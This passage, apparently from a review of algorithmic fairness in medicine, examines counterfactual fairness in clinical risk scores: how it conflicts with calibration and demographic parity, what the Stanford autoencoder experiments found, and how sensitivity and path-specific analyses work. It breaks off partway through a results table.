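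*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the Berkeley admissions example. The gap between men's and women's overall admission rates would then rule out counterfactual fairness. A hospital with reason to believe that U and A were independent could likewise rule it out if scores differed between groups.

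### What a fair score does at a treatment threshold

Suppose a patient's risk is a background risk that does not depend on group, plus 10 percentage points for members of group 1, who wait longer for care. The two groups are the same size and have the same mix of background risks. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove that the most accurate counterfactually fair score is an average of the best prediction for the patient's actual group and the best prediction for the other group, weighted by the groups' population shares. They assume that U is independent of the group A and that the record and group together determine U. In this example, that score is the background risk plus 5 percentage points for every patient.

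If two patients both have a background part of 14%, the true risk is 24% for the one in group 1 and 14% for the one in group 0, but both get a score of 19%. With a treatment threshold of 20%, the hospital misses the patient in group 1 and everyone else in that group whose true risk is at least 20% but below 25%. It also unnecessarily flags everyone in group 0 whose true risk is at least 15% but below 20%. No threshold can separate the two patients, because their scores are identical.

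A check of overall calibration would not reveal the problem. Half of the patients with a score of 19% have a risk of 24% and half have a risk of 14%, so 19% of them deteriorate overall.

When the groups differ in size, the error is larger for patients in the smaller group. If 20% of patients were in group 1, the fair score for the same two people would be 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 14% = 16%, which is 8 percentage points too low for the patient in group 1 and 2 points too high for the patient in group 0.

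Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy the best fair score loses. In mean squared error, the loss is

P(A = 0) × P(A = 1) × the average over U of (risk in group 1 − risk in group 0)².

With groups of equal size, this is 0.25 × 0.10² = 0.0025, equivalent to an error of 5 points for every patient. The loss disappears only if the group makes no difference to the risk of patients with the same background. Equal base rates do not guarantee this. For example, half of the patients might have a risk of 30% in group 1 and 10% in group 0, and the other half the reverse. Both base rates are then 20%, and the best fair score gives everyone 20%. This score is calibrated in both groups but does not distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

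Kusner and colleagues argue instead that if the group affects the outcome, a model should predict the closest approximation to the outcome that the group does not affect. This target is independent of the group, which in their view makes the incompatibility between equal error rates and predictive parity "irrelevant". But changing the target does not change the risk of the original outcome, which is still 24% for the patient with a score of 19%.

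Silva (2024), who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, addresses this difficulty in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva asks whether lending to business owners helps them when prejudice actually makes their businesses more likely to fail. One answer is that institutions should share the cost of failure, for example through public funds that reduce the borrower's potential losses. Another is to screen out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction and rank the remaining applicants by the fair score. The first answer does not carry over to medicine, because a hospital cannot take over a patient's risk of dying. The second does, but it requires an ordinary risk score alongside the fair one.

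### Is counterfactual fairness the same as demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that demographic parity also implies counterfactual fairness. They treat any score that satisfies demographic parity as the patient's background factor. The score is independent of the group, as they require of a background factor, and it stays the same when we imagine changing the group. A model that outputs this score is therefore counterfactually fair.

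Silva objects that a background factor must be a real cause of the patient's record, and that a developer cannot create one by relabelling a prediction. Silva's counterexample uses a normally distributed variable, which could be a blood marker. Suppose it averages 10 in group 0 and 14 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, and the score depends on how many standard deviations a patient is above their own group's average. This score satisfies demographic parity.

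Suppose a patient in group 1 has a marker of 18, two standard deviations above that group's average. The marker this patient would have had in group 0 depends on the correlation between a patient's markers in the two groups. With a correlation of 1, it would have been 14, also two standard deviations above average, and the score would not change. With a correlation of 0.5, it would have been 12 on average, and with no correlation, 10 on average, so in both cases the score is not counterfactually fair. The correlation cannot be estimated from any data, because each patient has a marker in only one group.

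Silva is right that a score can satisfy demographic parity and still fail counterfactual fairness under the true causal model. But the idea behind Rosenblatt and Witter's proof does support a weaker claim, that for any score satisfying demographic parity, we can build a causal model that fits the data and makes the score counterfactually fair. To do so, we treat the score as one background factor and add a second, independent factor that fills in the rest of each patient's record in the proportions observed in that patient's group. Silva notes that an adversary can also find a model that fits the data and makes the score unfair. We therefore cannot use hospital records to show that an informative score is counterfactually fair without outside reasons to believe a particular causal model.

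Silva agrees that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simple case, where U is independent of A and the criterion forbids every causal path from the group to the score. This is the direction of the implication that matters for calibration.

Rosenblatt and Witter also used the law school data to test the methods that Kusner and colleagues had proposed. Predictions based on an estimated hidden factor, the student's knowledge, passed a statistical test of demographic parity. Predictions based on the residuals of grades and exam scores clearly failed it, as did the residuals themselves. Silva considers this result meaningless if the underlying causal model was wrong. But it is a useful warning, because it shows that the residuals could not serve as background factors independent of race and sex.

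A much simpler method found each student's percentile within their own group, then gave them the prediction at that percentile of the whole population. Its typical error was 0.921, against 0.936 for the hidden-factor method, 0.908 for the leftover method and 0.881 for an unconstrained model. It also kept the order of students within each group, which the causal methods changed a great deal. In a hospital, such a change could rank a patient below someone from the same group who is less ill according to the unconstrained model.

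Path-specific fairness can be compatible with calibration because it does not imply demographic parity. Suppose a gene found only in group 1 raises the risk of a disease, and a blood marker reads higher in group 1 for harmless reasons. Doctors allow group membership to affect the score through the gene but not through the marker. A score equal to each patient's true risk is then calibrated and satisfies the path-specific criterion, although its average is higher in group 1. More generally, path-specific fairness and calibration can agree when group membership affects the outcome only along permitted paths.

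### Demographic parity among patients with the same background

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, offer a more precise link between the two criteria. They show that counterfactual fairness, in a version that allows for random noise, is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same background:

P(R ≤ r | U = u, A = 0) = P(R ≤ r | U = u, A = 1), for every r and u.

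The proof assumes that U is independent of A and that U can be determined from the record and the group together. Other influences on the record count as noise, and the imagined person gets a new draw of this noise. In the paper's school example, U is a student's ability, and a neighbour who disrupts the student's homework is noise. The original criterion holds all of a person's background circumstances fixed, including this noise. The new version only requires the two groups to have the same distribution of scores at each level of U.

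To find the most accurate fair prediction, they rank each person among members of the same group with the same background, then average the groups' predictions at that rank. Without noise, this is the average Zhou and colleagues derive, so it again gives the background part plus 5 points in the treatment example.

Averaging the formula over U gives ordinary demographic parity, so the conflict with calibration remains. Demographic parity does not imply the formula, however, as one simulation shows. A higher value of U raised an important variable in one group and lowered it in the other. A method that aimed only at overall parity removed the overall disparity but left a quarter of the original disparity among people with the same background. The proposed method removed both, but its error was about 18% larger.

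When the researchers used a neural network to estimate U in the law school data, a model that used only this estimate still had 69% of the original overall disparity between Black and white students. That could not happen if the estimate were independent of race. Even if the equations for the conditional criterion hold exactly, a developer who applies them to a poor estimate of U can keep the disparity they are meant to remove.

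### When the records cover selected patients

The opening proof depends on U being independent of A. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that a randomised trial achieves this independence by assigning treatments by chance, and they doubt that it holds in most fairness datasets. In the law school data, it would mean that every man who applied would still have gone to college and taken the entrance exam had he been born female. It would also mean that these hypothetical women would, as a group, have had the same grades as the women who really applied. Few people would believe this of the 1950s, when many women had poor access to higher education.

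U and A may be independent in the general population but not among hospital patients. Fawkes and colleagues prove that independence carries over only if changing a person's sex would multiply the chance of selection by the same ratio for every kind of person. Suppose a hospital admits 5% of the women and 6% of the men in its area each year, and admits every woman with a ruptured appendix. Independence would require a ratio of 6/5 for everyone, so the women with a ruptured appendix would need to have had a 120% chance of admission had they been men. This is impossible, so U and A are not independent among the admitted patients. Fawkes and colleagues use the same reasoning to rule out independence in a widely used dataset on adult incomes.

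They also prove that if U and A are independent in the general population, all truly counterfactually fair predictions satisfy demographic parity in the selected data only when U and A are also independent there. Otherwise, a counterfactually fair score can have a different average in each group, as calibration requires when the base rates differ.

### Three sources of bias and three group criteria

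Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out which group criterion corresponds to counterfactual fairness under different kinds of bias. Let V be the part of the record that the group does not affect. A counterfactually fair score depends only on V. They make three assumptions:

- Nothing else in the causal model influences both the group and the other variables.
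- The link between group and outcome is "purely spurious": for someone who already knows V and A, the rest of the record contains no further information about Y.
- The causal graph is *faithful*, which means that no two effects cancel exactly.

| Source of bias | Causal graph | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | V → true outcome → Y ← A | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | V – Y → selection ← A | Equalised odds |
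| Selection on predictors | Y ← V → selection ← A | Calibration |

The dash means that the influence may run in either direction. Where arrows from two causes meet at the same variable, the causes can be unrelated in the whole population but related among cases with a particular value of that variable. For example, if a hospital rarely admits members of group 1, those it does admit will tend to have had a stronger medical reason.

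**Measurement error.** Suppose 20% of each group has a disease, and doctors enter a diagnosis code for every case in group 0 but only half the cases in group 1. V is unrelated to the group, so counterfactual fairness matches demographic parity. A fair score calibrated to the disease itself would average 20% in both groups. Someone who checked it against the codes would wrongly conclude that it overestimates risk twofold in group 1. But a developer who has only the codes cannot train that score. With groups of equal size, the best fair score for predicting codes would average 15% in both groups, which underestimates the disease in each.

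**Selection on the label.** Anthis and Veitch give the example of laboratory tests, which people are more likely to have if they are ill or of higher socioeconomic status. Suppose a town has two groups of 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group have a disease. A clinic tests everyone in group 0. In group 1, it tests all 200 people with the disease but only 200 of the 800 without it, because the others cannot easily get appointments. A model flags people who have a certain symptom. Group membership does not affect the symptom, and in each group 70% of people with the disease and 10% of those without it have the symptom.

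The flag therefore satisfies equalised odds in the clinic's records but fails predictive parity, because 140 of 220 flagged people in group 0 have the disease (64%), compared with 140 of 160 in group 1 (88%). In the whole town, 64% of flagged people in each group would have the disease.

**Selection on predictors.** Now suppose that a hospital admits patients according to their group and how ill they are on arrival, and that group does not affect severity. Mild cases have a 10% risk of deteriorating and severe cases a 40% risk. In group 0, the hospital admits 500 mild and 500 severe cases. In group 1, it admits all 500 severe cases but only 100 of the 500 mild ones. The base rate among admitted patients is 25% in group 0 and 35% in group 1.

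A score of 10% for mild cases and 40% for severe ones is calibrated in both groups. It is also counterfactually fair, because each patient would have been equally ill in the other group. The conflict described at the beginning does not arise, because admission has made severity statistically dependent on group. But the score does not satisfy demographic parity, and at a 15% threshold its false positive rate is 40% in group 0 and 77% in group 1.

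Anthis and Veitch use "calibration" to mean predictive parity, as defined in earlier sections, and extend the result to scores. They require the same score to correspond to the same risk in each group, so a score that was double the true risk for everyone could qualify. The hospital's score also meets the stricter definition, which requires scores to match the actual risk.

Group membership does not affect the true outcome in any of the three graphs. If longer waits really make patients in group 1 sicker, counterfactual fairness no longer agrees with calibration, and the choice between the criteria matters most in this case.

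Training a model to meet the matching group criterion may not make it counterfactually fair, although Anthis and Veitch suggest that developers could use this approach. A model trained to satisfy demographic parity can do so by making several effects of the group cancel out, which the faithfulness assumption rules out. Silva's blood marker score works this way. Failing the matching criterion is therefore good evidence against counterfactual fairness if the graph is right, but passing it after being trained to do so is weak evidence in favour.

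### Can the fair score be the most accurate one?

Anthis and Veitch also claim that fairness and accuracy need not conflict. They prove that if the bias comes from selection on predictors, the best counterfactually fair model trained on biased data is the most accurate model of any kind for a population without the bias. The same holds for selection on the label, provided that the outcome is equally common in the biased and unbiased populations. They give no such guarantee for measurement error.

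They tested this with income records from American adults, adding a simulated group and then each kind of bias. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the unbiased data.

| Source of bias | Ordinary model | Fair model | Model trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 80.31% | 82.04% | 86.74% |
| Selection on the label | 85.66% | 86.63% | 86.55% |
| Selection on predictors | 87.00% | 86.99% | 86.80% |

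With selection on the label, the fair model scored about one percentage point higher than the ordinary model and did as well as a model trained on unbiased data. With selection on predictors, fairness made no difference. This fits the theory, because V already contains everything useful about the outcome and an ordinary model can learn to ignore the group. With measurement error, the fair model did better than the ordinary one but scored almost five points lower than the model trained on unbiased data. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points are probably due to chance, since in theory a fair model cannot beat the best model for the unbiased population.

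The condition for selection on the label will often fail in medicine, because people with a disease are more likely to be in the records. At the clinic, 29% of the people tested (400 of 1,400) have the disease, compared with 20% of the town. A fair model trained on the clinic's records would give flagged people a risk of 74% (280/380), whereas the risk for flagged people in the town is 64%. Making the model fair does not correct this error, but developers could correct it if they know how common the disease is in the town.

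The claim also fails if the group affects the outcome. In the treatment example, suppose the hospital eliminates the longer waits in group 1. Everyone's risk is then the background part alone, so the fair score, which adds 5 points, is too high for every patient. Before the change, it was 5 points too low for group 1 and 5 points too high for the other group. The fair score is not the most accurate one either before or after the change.

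### Fair decisions that every party would trade away

In a hospital, the theorem that Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate with college admissions would apply to rules for allocating a limited number of treatments, not to risk scores. For almost every distribution of patients, a rule that meets the causal definitions it covers is worse for all the parties than some other rule within the hospital's capacity. The conditions are:

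- The parties have *consistent* preferences. They agree on which patients are worth treating and on the order of priority within each group, but may differ in how much extra weight they give to treating members of a disadvantaged group.
- The value of treating a patient varies continuously, so there are no large clusters of patients with exactly the same value.
- Each group includes some patients whom it would be worthwhile to treat.

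If there are finitely many kinds of patient, "almost every" means that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible distributions, just as a line takes up no area in a square.

The theorem covers counterfactual equalised odds, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, under mild further conditions. It also covers *conditional principal fairness*, which requires equal treatment rates among patients who share selected characteristics and both potential outcomes, Y⁰ and Y¹. It does not cover counterfactual predictive parity in general. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for that criterion only under particular distributions, in which the disadvantaged group has a lower average chance of success.

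The treatment example shows that allocating treatment by fair scores can work against both preventing deterioration and helping group 1. Suppose that patients at higher risk benefit more from treatment and the hospital treats those with the highest fair scores. It treats a patient in group 0 with a background part of 15% and a score of 20%, but not a patient in group 1 with a background part of 14% and a score of 19%. Their true risks are 15% and 24%, respectively. Treating the second patient instead would help someone at higher risk and increase the share of treatments that go to group 1.

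Counterfactual equalised odds fails for a different reason. With consistent preferences, any rule that is not worse for everyone sets a threshold in each group and treats the patients above it. Counterfactual equalised odds requires the groups to have equal treatment rates among patients who would deteriorate without treatment, so one group's threshold determines the other's, and the hospital's capacity then fixes both. The one remaining pair of thresholds would also have to treat the same share of each group's patients who would stay well without treatment, which would be a coincidence.

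The theorem matters less where its conditions fail. For example, preferences are not consistent if one doctor gives priority to the patients at highest risk and another to those most likely to respond, because the two doctors would rank patients within a group differently. Silva adds that decisions about limited places depend on how applicants compare, which is not part of counterfactual fairness.

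Nilforoshan and colleagues' other main result, that some fair rules amount to a lottery, does carry over to scores. Suppose a patient in either group, whatever their record, might have had any possible record if they had belonged to the other group. Counterfactual fairness requires the patient with the highest score to get the same score under every record they might have had in the other group, so everyone in the other group gets the highest score. The same argument in reverse gives everyone in the first group that score too. If the record also contains something that group does not affect, such as age, the score may vary with age but with nothing else.

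A score that is the same for everyone is calibrated in both groups only if their base rates are equal. This result does not apply to the emergency department example because belonging to group 1 raises every patient's severity by exactly three points, so each record has only one counterpart in the other group. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such fixed shifts to be rare in practice.

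## Experiments that simulate counterfactual patients from hospital records

The counterfactual patients described so far came from invented equations. A hospital has records of each patient only in the group they actually belong to, so researchers applying these criteria have to estimate the equations or do without them. Pfohl and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the equations from records at Stanford, then trained risk models to meet their own criterion, individual equalised counterfactual odds.

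### The Stanford records

The data covered 129,633 adults who entered hospital in 2010 or later and stayed for more than 24 hours. At 11:59 pm on the day of admission, the models predicted whether each patient would die before discharge (2.3% did) and whether they would stay at least seven days (20.1% did). For each outcome, the researchers ran separate experiments for race or ethnicity, sex and age.

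Each patient's record, X, consisted of 368,117 yes/no entries, each showing whether a particular diagnosis, procedure, prescription, laboratory test order or type of visit appeared anywhere in the patient's history. The record left out test results, vital signs and doctors' notes.

### How the network simulates another group

In the causal graph described earlier, U and A together produce X and Y. No arrow connects X and Y, so someone who already knew U and A would learn nothing more about the outcome from the record.

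Nobody recorded U, so the researchers represented it as 128 numbers per patient and estimated them with a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. They adapted a version from *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (2017), which was designed to estimate the effects of treatments when a hidden confounder leaves traces in the data. It works as follows:

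1. An encoder reads the patient's record and group and estimates a range of likely values for each of the 128 numbers.
2. The program draws a value from each range. Together, these values are the patient's U.
3. Two decoders use U and A to reconstruct the record and predict the outcome.

The program simulates the patient in another group by keeping U, changing A and running the decoders again. Training optimises the network for accurate reconstructions and predictions.

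Training also has to keep information about the group out of U. If one of the 128 numbers reflected a patient's race, it would stay the same when the program changed A, and the simulated patient would still partly reflect the original race. The researchers therefore added a penalty based on *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of how much two samples differ in distribution. The penalty rises if the values of U in any group depart from a standard normal distribution. If every group matches that distribution, U is independent of A.

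But this independence may not hold among real hospital patients, as the previous section explained. Imposing it also makes the network attribute every difference in outcome rates between groups to the group itself. For example, the death rate was much higher among patients whose race was "unknown", so the network models unknown race as a cause of death. It seems more likely that some patients were too ill to state their race, or died before staff recorded it.

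### The training loss, term by term

The risk model is a separate network. In the original design it takes the record and group as inputs, but in practice the researchers gave it U and A. The score for another group, R(a′), therefore comes from the same U with a different value of A. For each patient, training minimises

J(R, Y) + λ₁ × J(R(a′), Y(a′)) + λ₂ × 1[Y = Y(a′)] × (logit R(a′) − logit R)²,

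with the last two terms summed over all the other groups.

- **Accuracy for the real patient.** J is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. It equals −ln R if the patient has the outcome and −ln(1 − R) if not.
- **Accuracy for the simulated patient.** The λ₁ term applies the same penalty to the score in the other group, using the simulated outcome there.
- **Agreement between the two scores.** The λ₂ term penalises a difference between the scores. The bracket equals 1 if the two outcomes agree and 0 if they differ, in which case there is no penalty. The logit of R is ln(R/(1 − R)).

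Suppose a patient has a score of 20%, would have had a score of 10% in the other group, and has a short stay in both groups. The accuracy terms are −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and the agreement term is (−2.20 + 1.39)² = 0.66. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, the loss is 0.99. The logit makes the penalty sensitive to small differences between low scores. A gap between 1% and 2% adds about as much to the penalty as a gap between 20% and 34%.

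The bracket is meant to let scores differ when the group changes the outcome. However, the program draws the simulated outcome at random from the decoder's predicted probability. If a patient's risk of a long stay is 20% in both groups, two random draws will still disagree 32% of the time. When the group does change the risk, the outcomes will still often agree by chance. Matching pairs therefore occur among almost all kinds of patient, and the penalty reaches zero only if the model gives the same score in every group. With a large λ₂, the method enforces something close to ordinary counterfactual fairness.

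### Accuracy and the fairness gap

The table gives the results for race and ethnicity. The baseline is an ordinary neural network that uses the full record and all the sensitive attributes. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it. The gap is the average agreement penalty per patient before it is multiplied by λ₂.

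| Model | Long stay: AUC | Long stay: gap | Mortality: AUC | Mortality: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.851 | – | 0.893 | – |
| λ₂ = 0 | 0.843 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
| λ₂ = 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.0106 | 0.856 | 0.0189 |
| λ₂ = 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.00111 | 0.820 | 0.00456 |
| λ₂ = 1 | 0.845 | 0.000111 | 0.800 | 0.000355 |
| λ₂ = 10 | 0.843 | 0.0000244 | 0.800 | 0.00000122 |

For long stays, the gap shrank about a thousandfold with almost no further loss of accuracy. For mortality, it shrank about 76,000-fold, but the AUC fell from 0.893 to 0.800. More than a third of that fall was already present at λ₂ = 0, when training did not penalise disagreement. The model at that setting used 128 numbers in place of the full record and was trained with each simulated patient weighted ten times as heavily as the real one.

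How the researchers selected models also affects the comparison. For each value of λ₂, they reported the model with the smallest gap on a separate set of patients, regardless of its accuracy. λ₁ was zero in 15 of the 30 models reported across the six experiments, so their training ignored accuracy for simulated patients.

Without the penalty (λ₂ = 0), changing Black patients' race to any other lowered their predicted risk of a long stay on average, even when the simulated outcome stayed the same. Changing other patients' race to Black raised their predicted risk. The penalty greatly reduced these differences.

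The loss of accuracy varied between groups. At the strongest penalty, the AUC for mortality fell from 0.869 to 0.768 among white patients, but only from 0.899 to 0.890 among Black patients. The estimate for Black patients is very uncertain, because only roughly ten of the about 520 Black patients in the test set died.

For sex, a weak penalty shrank the mortality gap about a hundredfold, from 0.0363 to 0.000355, while the AUC fell only from 0.879 to 0.868. The strongest penalty reduced the AUC to 0.760. A hospital's choice of λ₂ can therefore matter as much as its choice of fairness criterion.

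### What happened to calibration

The main tables and the appendix contain no calibration curves. They give *Brier scores*, the average squared difference between a patient's predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. The Brier score combines calibration with how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't, so it cannot show whether a predicted risk of 20% means a 20% risk in every group.

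It does provide a warning about the mortality models. Giving every patient a risk of 2.3% would produce a Brier score of 0.023 × 0.977 = 0.0225. The models penalised for racial disagreement scored between 0.0228 and 0.0253, which is slightly worse. For a calibrated score,

Brier score = base rate × (1 − base rate) − variance of the scores,

so a calibrated model that distinguishes between patients should beat the constant forecast. These models did distinguish between patients, with AUCs of at least 0.80, so they were probably miscalibrated. The comparison is approximate, because the death rate in the test set may not have been exactly 2.3%.

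Pfohl and colleagues also describe the baseline model for long stays as less well calibrated for men than for women, with Brier scores of 0.136 and 0.099, but most of this apparent difference reflects the base rates. Long stays were more common among men (24.5%, compared with 16.7%), so predicting the base rate for every patient would give Brier scores of 0.185 for men and 0.139 for women. The model's scores were 26% and 29% lower than these.

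The conflict described in the previous section is another reason to expect miscalibration at the strongest penalties, which push every group towards the same average score. Equal averages cannot match death rates of 7.2% among patients of unknown race and about 2% among white patients. The Brier score for patients of unknown race rose from 0.037 to 0.056, but only a calibration curve for each group could show how far scores were from actual risks. The paper also gives no false positive or false negative rates at a treatment threshold. The experiment therefore measures the conflict between fairness and accuracy, but not the size of the conflict between fairness and calibration.

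### Why the result holds only inside the learned model

The researchers measured the fairness gap using patients simulated by the same network that supplied the training examples. They acknowledge that this network can reproduce the observed data and still be wrong about the counterfactuals, so a model that passes their test may be unfair in reality.

Their own figures for long stays illustrate the problem. About 24% of Black patients and 20% of white patients had one. Suppose that the groups have the same background factors, so the whole difference is an effect of race. Two causal models could then explain the figures:

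| Would the patient have a long stay? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In either group | 20% | 4.8% |
| Only if Black | 4% | 19.2% |
| Only if white | 0% | 15.2% |
| In neither group | 76% | 60.8% |

Both models give an outcome rate of 24% for Black patients and 20% for white patients. In model 1, 96% of patients would have the same outcome in either group, so the individual criterion requires equal predictions for nearly everyone. In model 2, only about 66% would have the same outcome in either group. Hospital data cannot show which model is right, because each patient's outcome is observed in only one group.

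*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves a general version of this result. Knowing the whole causal graph, and that there is no hidden confounding, is not enough to calculate the measures behind counterfactual fairness from observed data. The paper constructs two models that have the same graph and observed distribution but differ substantially in counterfactual fairness.

Extra assumptions can make the counterfactuals calculable, or *identified*. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) discusses the assumption that each variable has a one-to-one relationship with its background factor once its other causes are fixed. For a blood marker, this would usually mean that a patient at the 90th percentile in one group would also have been at the 90th percentile in the other. The Stanford records consisted entirely of yes/no entries, which cannot satisfy this assumption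 if the background factor is continuous, since many degrees of illness lead to the same entry (for example, "has a diabetes diagnosis").

Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, tested the kind of autoencoder that Pfohl and colleagues adapted. It seemed reliable in some simple situations, but gave wrong treatment effects when the hidden factor was misspecified or the data had a complex distribution. Hospital records are likely to have both problems, so the network that Pfohl and colleagues used may fail for these reasons too.

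Newer generators can simulate patients in much more detail. Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, trained one on 400 million entries from more than 300,000 patients. They then changed the age or laboratory results of people in hospital with COVID-19 and simulated the next seven days. Simulated deaths increased with age and with markers of inflammation and poor kidney function, as doctors would expect. This is a useful check on average patterns, but both models in the table above would also pass such a check.

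True counterfactuals are unavailable, so *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (2023) tests whether a model treats pairs of similar real people alike. This avoids relying on a simulator, but it compares two different people rather than one person with their own counterfactual. As the emergency department example showed, two patients with the same record can have different background factors.

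### Hidden confounding and uncertain graphs

Researchers who cannot verify a causal model can still examine how much their conclusions depend on it. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, start with a prediction model that is counterfactually fair if the parts of the recorded variables left unexplained by the causal equations are uncorrelated. They then suppose that hidden factors create correlations up to some limit, refit the equations and find the correlations that make the prediction model look most unfair. They measure unfairness as the average squared change in a person's prediction when the person's group is changed. A hospital could decide how much unfairness it would tolerate, find the smallest correlation that would produce that much and ask doctors whether such a correlation is plausible.

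They tried this on the law school data and on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation. In both, unfairness rose at small correlations, levelled off, then rose again at very high ones, but it always stayed below the figures for two ordinary models. However, the researchers measured the ordinary models' unfairness differently, by how far their predictions differed from the fair model's. The experiments also left out any hidden correlation between race and the other variables, even though selection into hospital can create one.

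Hidden confounding can leave the overall counterfactual intact while distorting the individual routes. In the emergency department, severity equals hours waited plus U₂. Suppose staff see patients sooner if they arrive in a worse condition, so each extra hour of waiting not due to the group goes with half a point less illness on arrival. Someone who overlooks this and fits the equation by regression gets

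severity = 1 + 0.5 × hours waited + 1.5A + remainder.

For the patient in group 1 who waited six hours and has a severity of 8, the remainder is 2.5. Changing the group along every route still gives the correct severity of 5. But changing only the wait, from six hours to three, gives a severity of 6.5 and a score of 16.25%, when the correct figures are 5 and 12.5%. At the 15% threshold, a path-specific correction based on this equation would wrongly flag the patient.

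The graph itself may also be wrong. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) improves the simulation of counterfactuals but still requires a graph. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) note in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs. Their method runs an algorithm on many random resamples of the data to find plausible graphs, subject to rules such as "nothing causes a person's race". It then repeats the fairness audit with each graph and reports the range of results.

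In a simulation with 1,000 people and three variables, ruling out causes of the group reduced the average variance of a logistic regression's counterfactual scores from 0.0126 to 0.0006. Forbidding an arrow from the group to one of the other variables reduced it to 0.0001 and also lowered the measured unfairness. A narrow range therefore shows that the permitted graphs agree, but they may agree because the researchers excluded the correct one. The method also uses a single set of equations for each graph in each resample, so it does not capture the disagreement between models 1 and 2 above.

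A more cautious approach is to report every value that the data allow. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for a score that predicts reoffending. For a hospital, a wide range would at least show that the records are not sufficient to answer the question.

### Changing only the race or sex field

Some studies avoid causal modelling by changing one field in a patient's record and leaving the rest unchanged. Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, did this with 173,856 visits to an American emergency department. Their model predicted whether a patient would wait at least 30 minutes, which happened in 48% of visits, and had an AUC of 0.81.

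The model missed 24% of long waits among white patients and 15% among Hispanic patients, but its false positive rates were 25% and 38% respectively. The researchers then relabelled women as men, Black or Hispanic patients as white, and uninsured patients as insured, keeping everything else the same. Overall accuracy stayed at 75% and the false negative rate at 21%.

These figures do not show how many patients' predictions changed. If changing the sex field corrected 1,000 predictions and made another 1,000 wrong, accuracy would stay the same even though 2,000 patients' predictions had changed. The comparison also uses patients' actual waiting times, which might have been different if they had belonged to another group.

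Reporting the changed predictions directly would fix the first problem by showing whether the model uses the field. This requires no causal assumptions because the experiment is on the model rather than the patient. But it would still miss discrimination that acts through other variables. For example, the emergency department score would pass because it uses only severity, which longer waits have raised in group 1.

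Flipping can also make a fair model look unfair. In the earlier blood marker example, the counterfactually fair score was

R = 10% + 2% × X − 8% × A.

For the patient in group 1 with a marker of 8, changing only the group field raises the score from 18% to 26%, which suggests bias. The score would stay at 18% if the marker changed too. The regression that left out the group passes the test of changing only the group field, although it is not counterfactually fair.

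*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) compared flipping race alone with a method that also changes related parts of the record. It used data from 1,686 children to predict urinary tract infections, a prediction that helps doctors decide whether to take a urine sample with a catheter. In the second method, a language model rewrote each child's record after race was changed. The model was given no causal rules, and 32% of the rewritten records violated dependencies that a separate algorithm had found in the data.

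The researchers used each set of altered records to find a direction in the prediction model's internal activity associated with race, then shifted the activity along it. With the flipped records, this reduced the average effect of race on predictions by 15.4 percentage points and accuracy by 5.5 points. With the rewritten records, the effect fell by only 2.1 points and accuracy did not change. The flipped records may have described unrealistic children, so that the correction removed more than the influence of race. But the comparison is imperfect, because only 271 rewritten records remained after filtering and each correction's effect was measured on its own type of altered record.

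An intermediate option is to alter variables that act as proxies for group membership. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, shifts such variables towards the average of a reference group. Its developers knew which variables to shift because they had put the bias into synthetic data. They warn against treating the result as a causal intervention on real patients.

### Separating the routes in health data

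Flipping measures only the direct route from the group field to the score. Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, also estimate the effects that act through other parts of the record. They divide the variables other than the group and outcome into two sets. One contains the patient's clinical history, which the group may influence. The other contains background variables, such as other demographic details and how often the person uses healthcare. This gives three effects:

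- The *direct effect* is the change in predictions if the group changes but the clinical history does not.
- The *indirect effect* acts through the clinical history.
- The *spurious effect* comes from background variables that are associated with the group but, by assumption, not caused by it.

This division means researchers don't have to draw a detailed graph for every disease, but it relies on strong assumptions. For example, if racism makes it harder for some patients to see a doctor, healthcare use is partly an effect of race, and the method will misclassify that route as spurious.

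The researchers predicted heart attack, lupus and type 2 diabetes using records from a New York medical centre with about 5.3 million patients. For schizophrenia, they used insurance claims from a database of 25 million Medicaid patients in 11 states. They estimated each effect on the recorded diagnoses and on an ordinary model's flags. The table gives the results in percentage points. A positive direct effect means more diagnoses or flags for men or for Black patients.

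| Disease | Groups | Direct: diagnoses | Direct: flags | Indirect: diagnoses | Indirect: flags |
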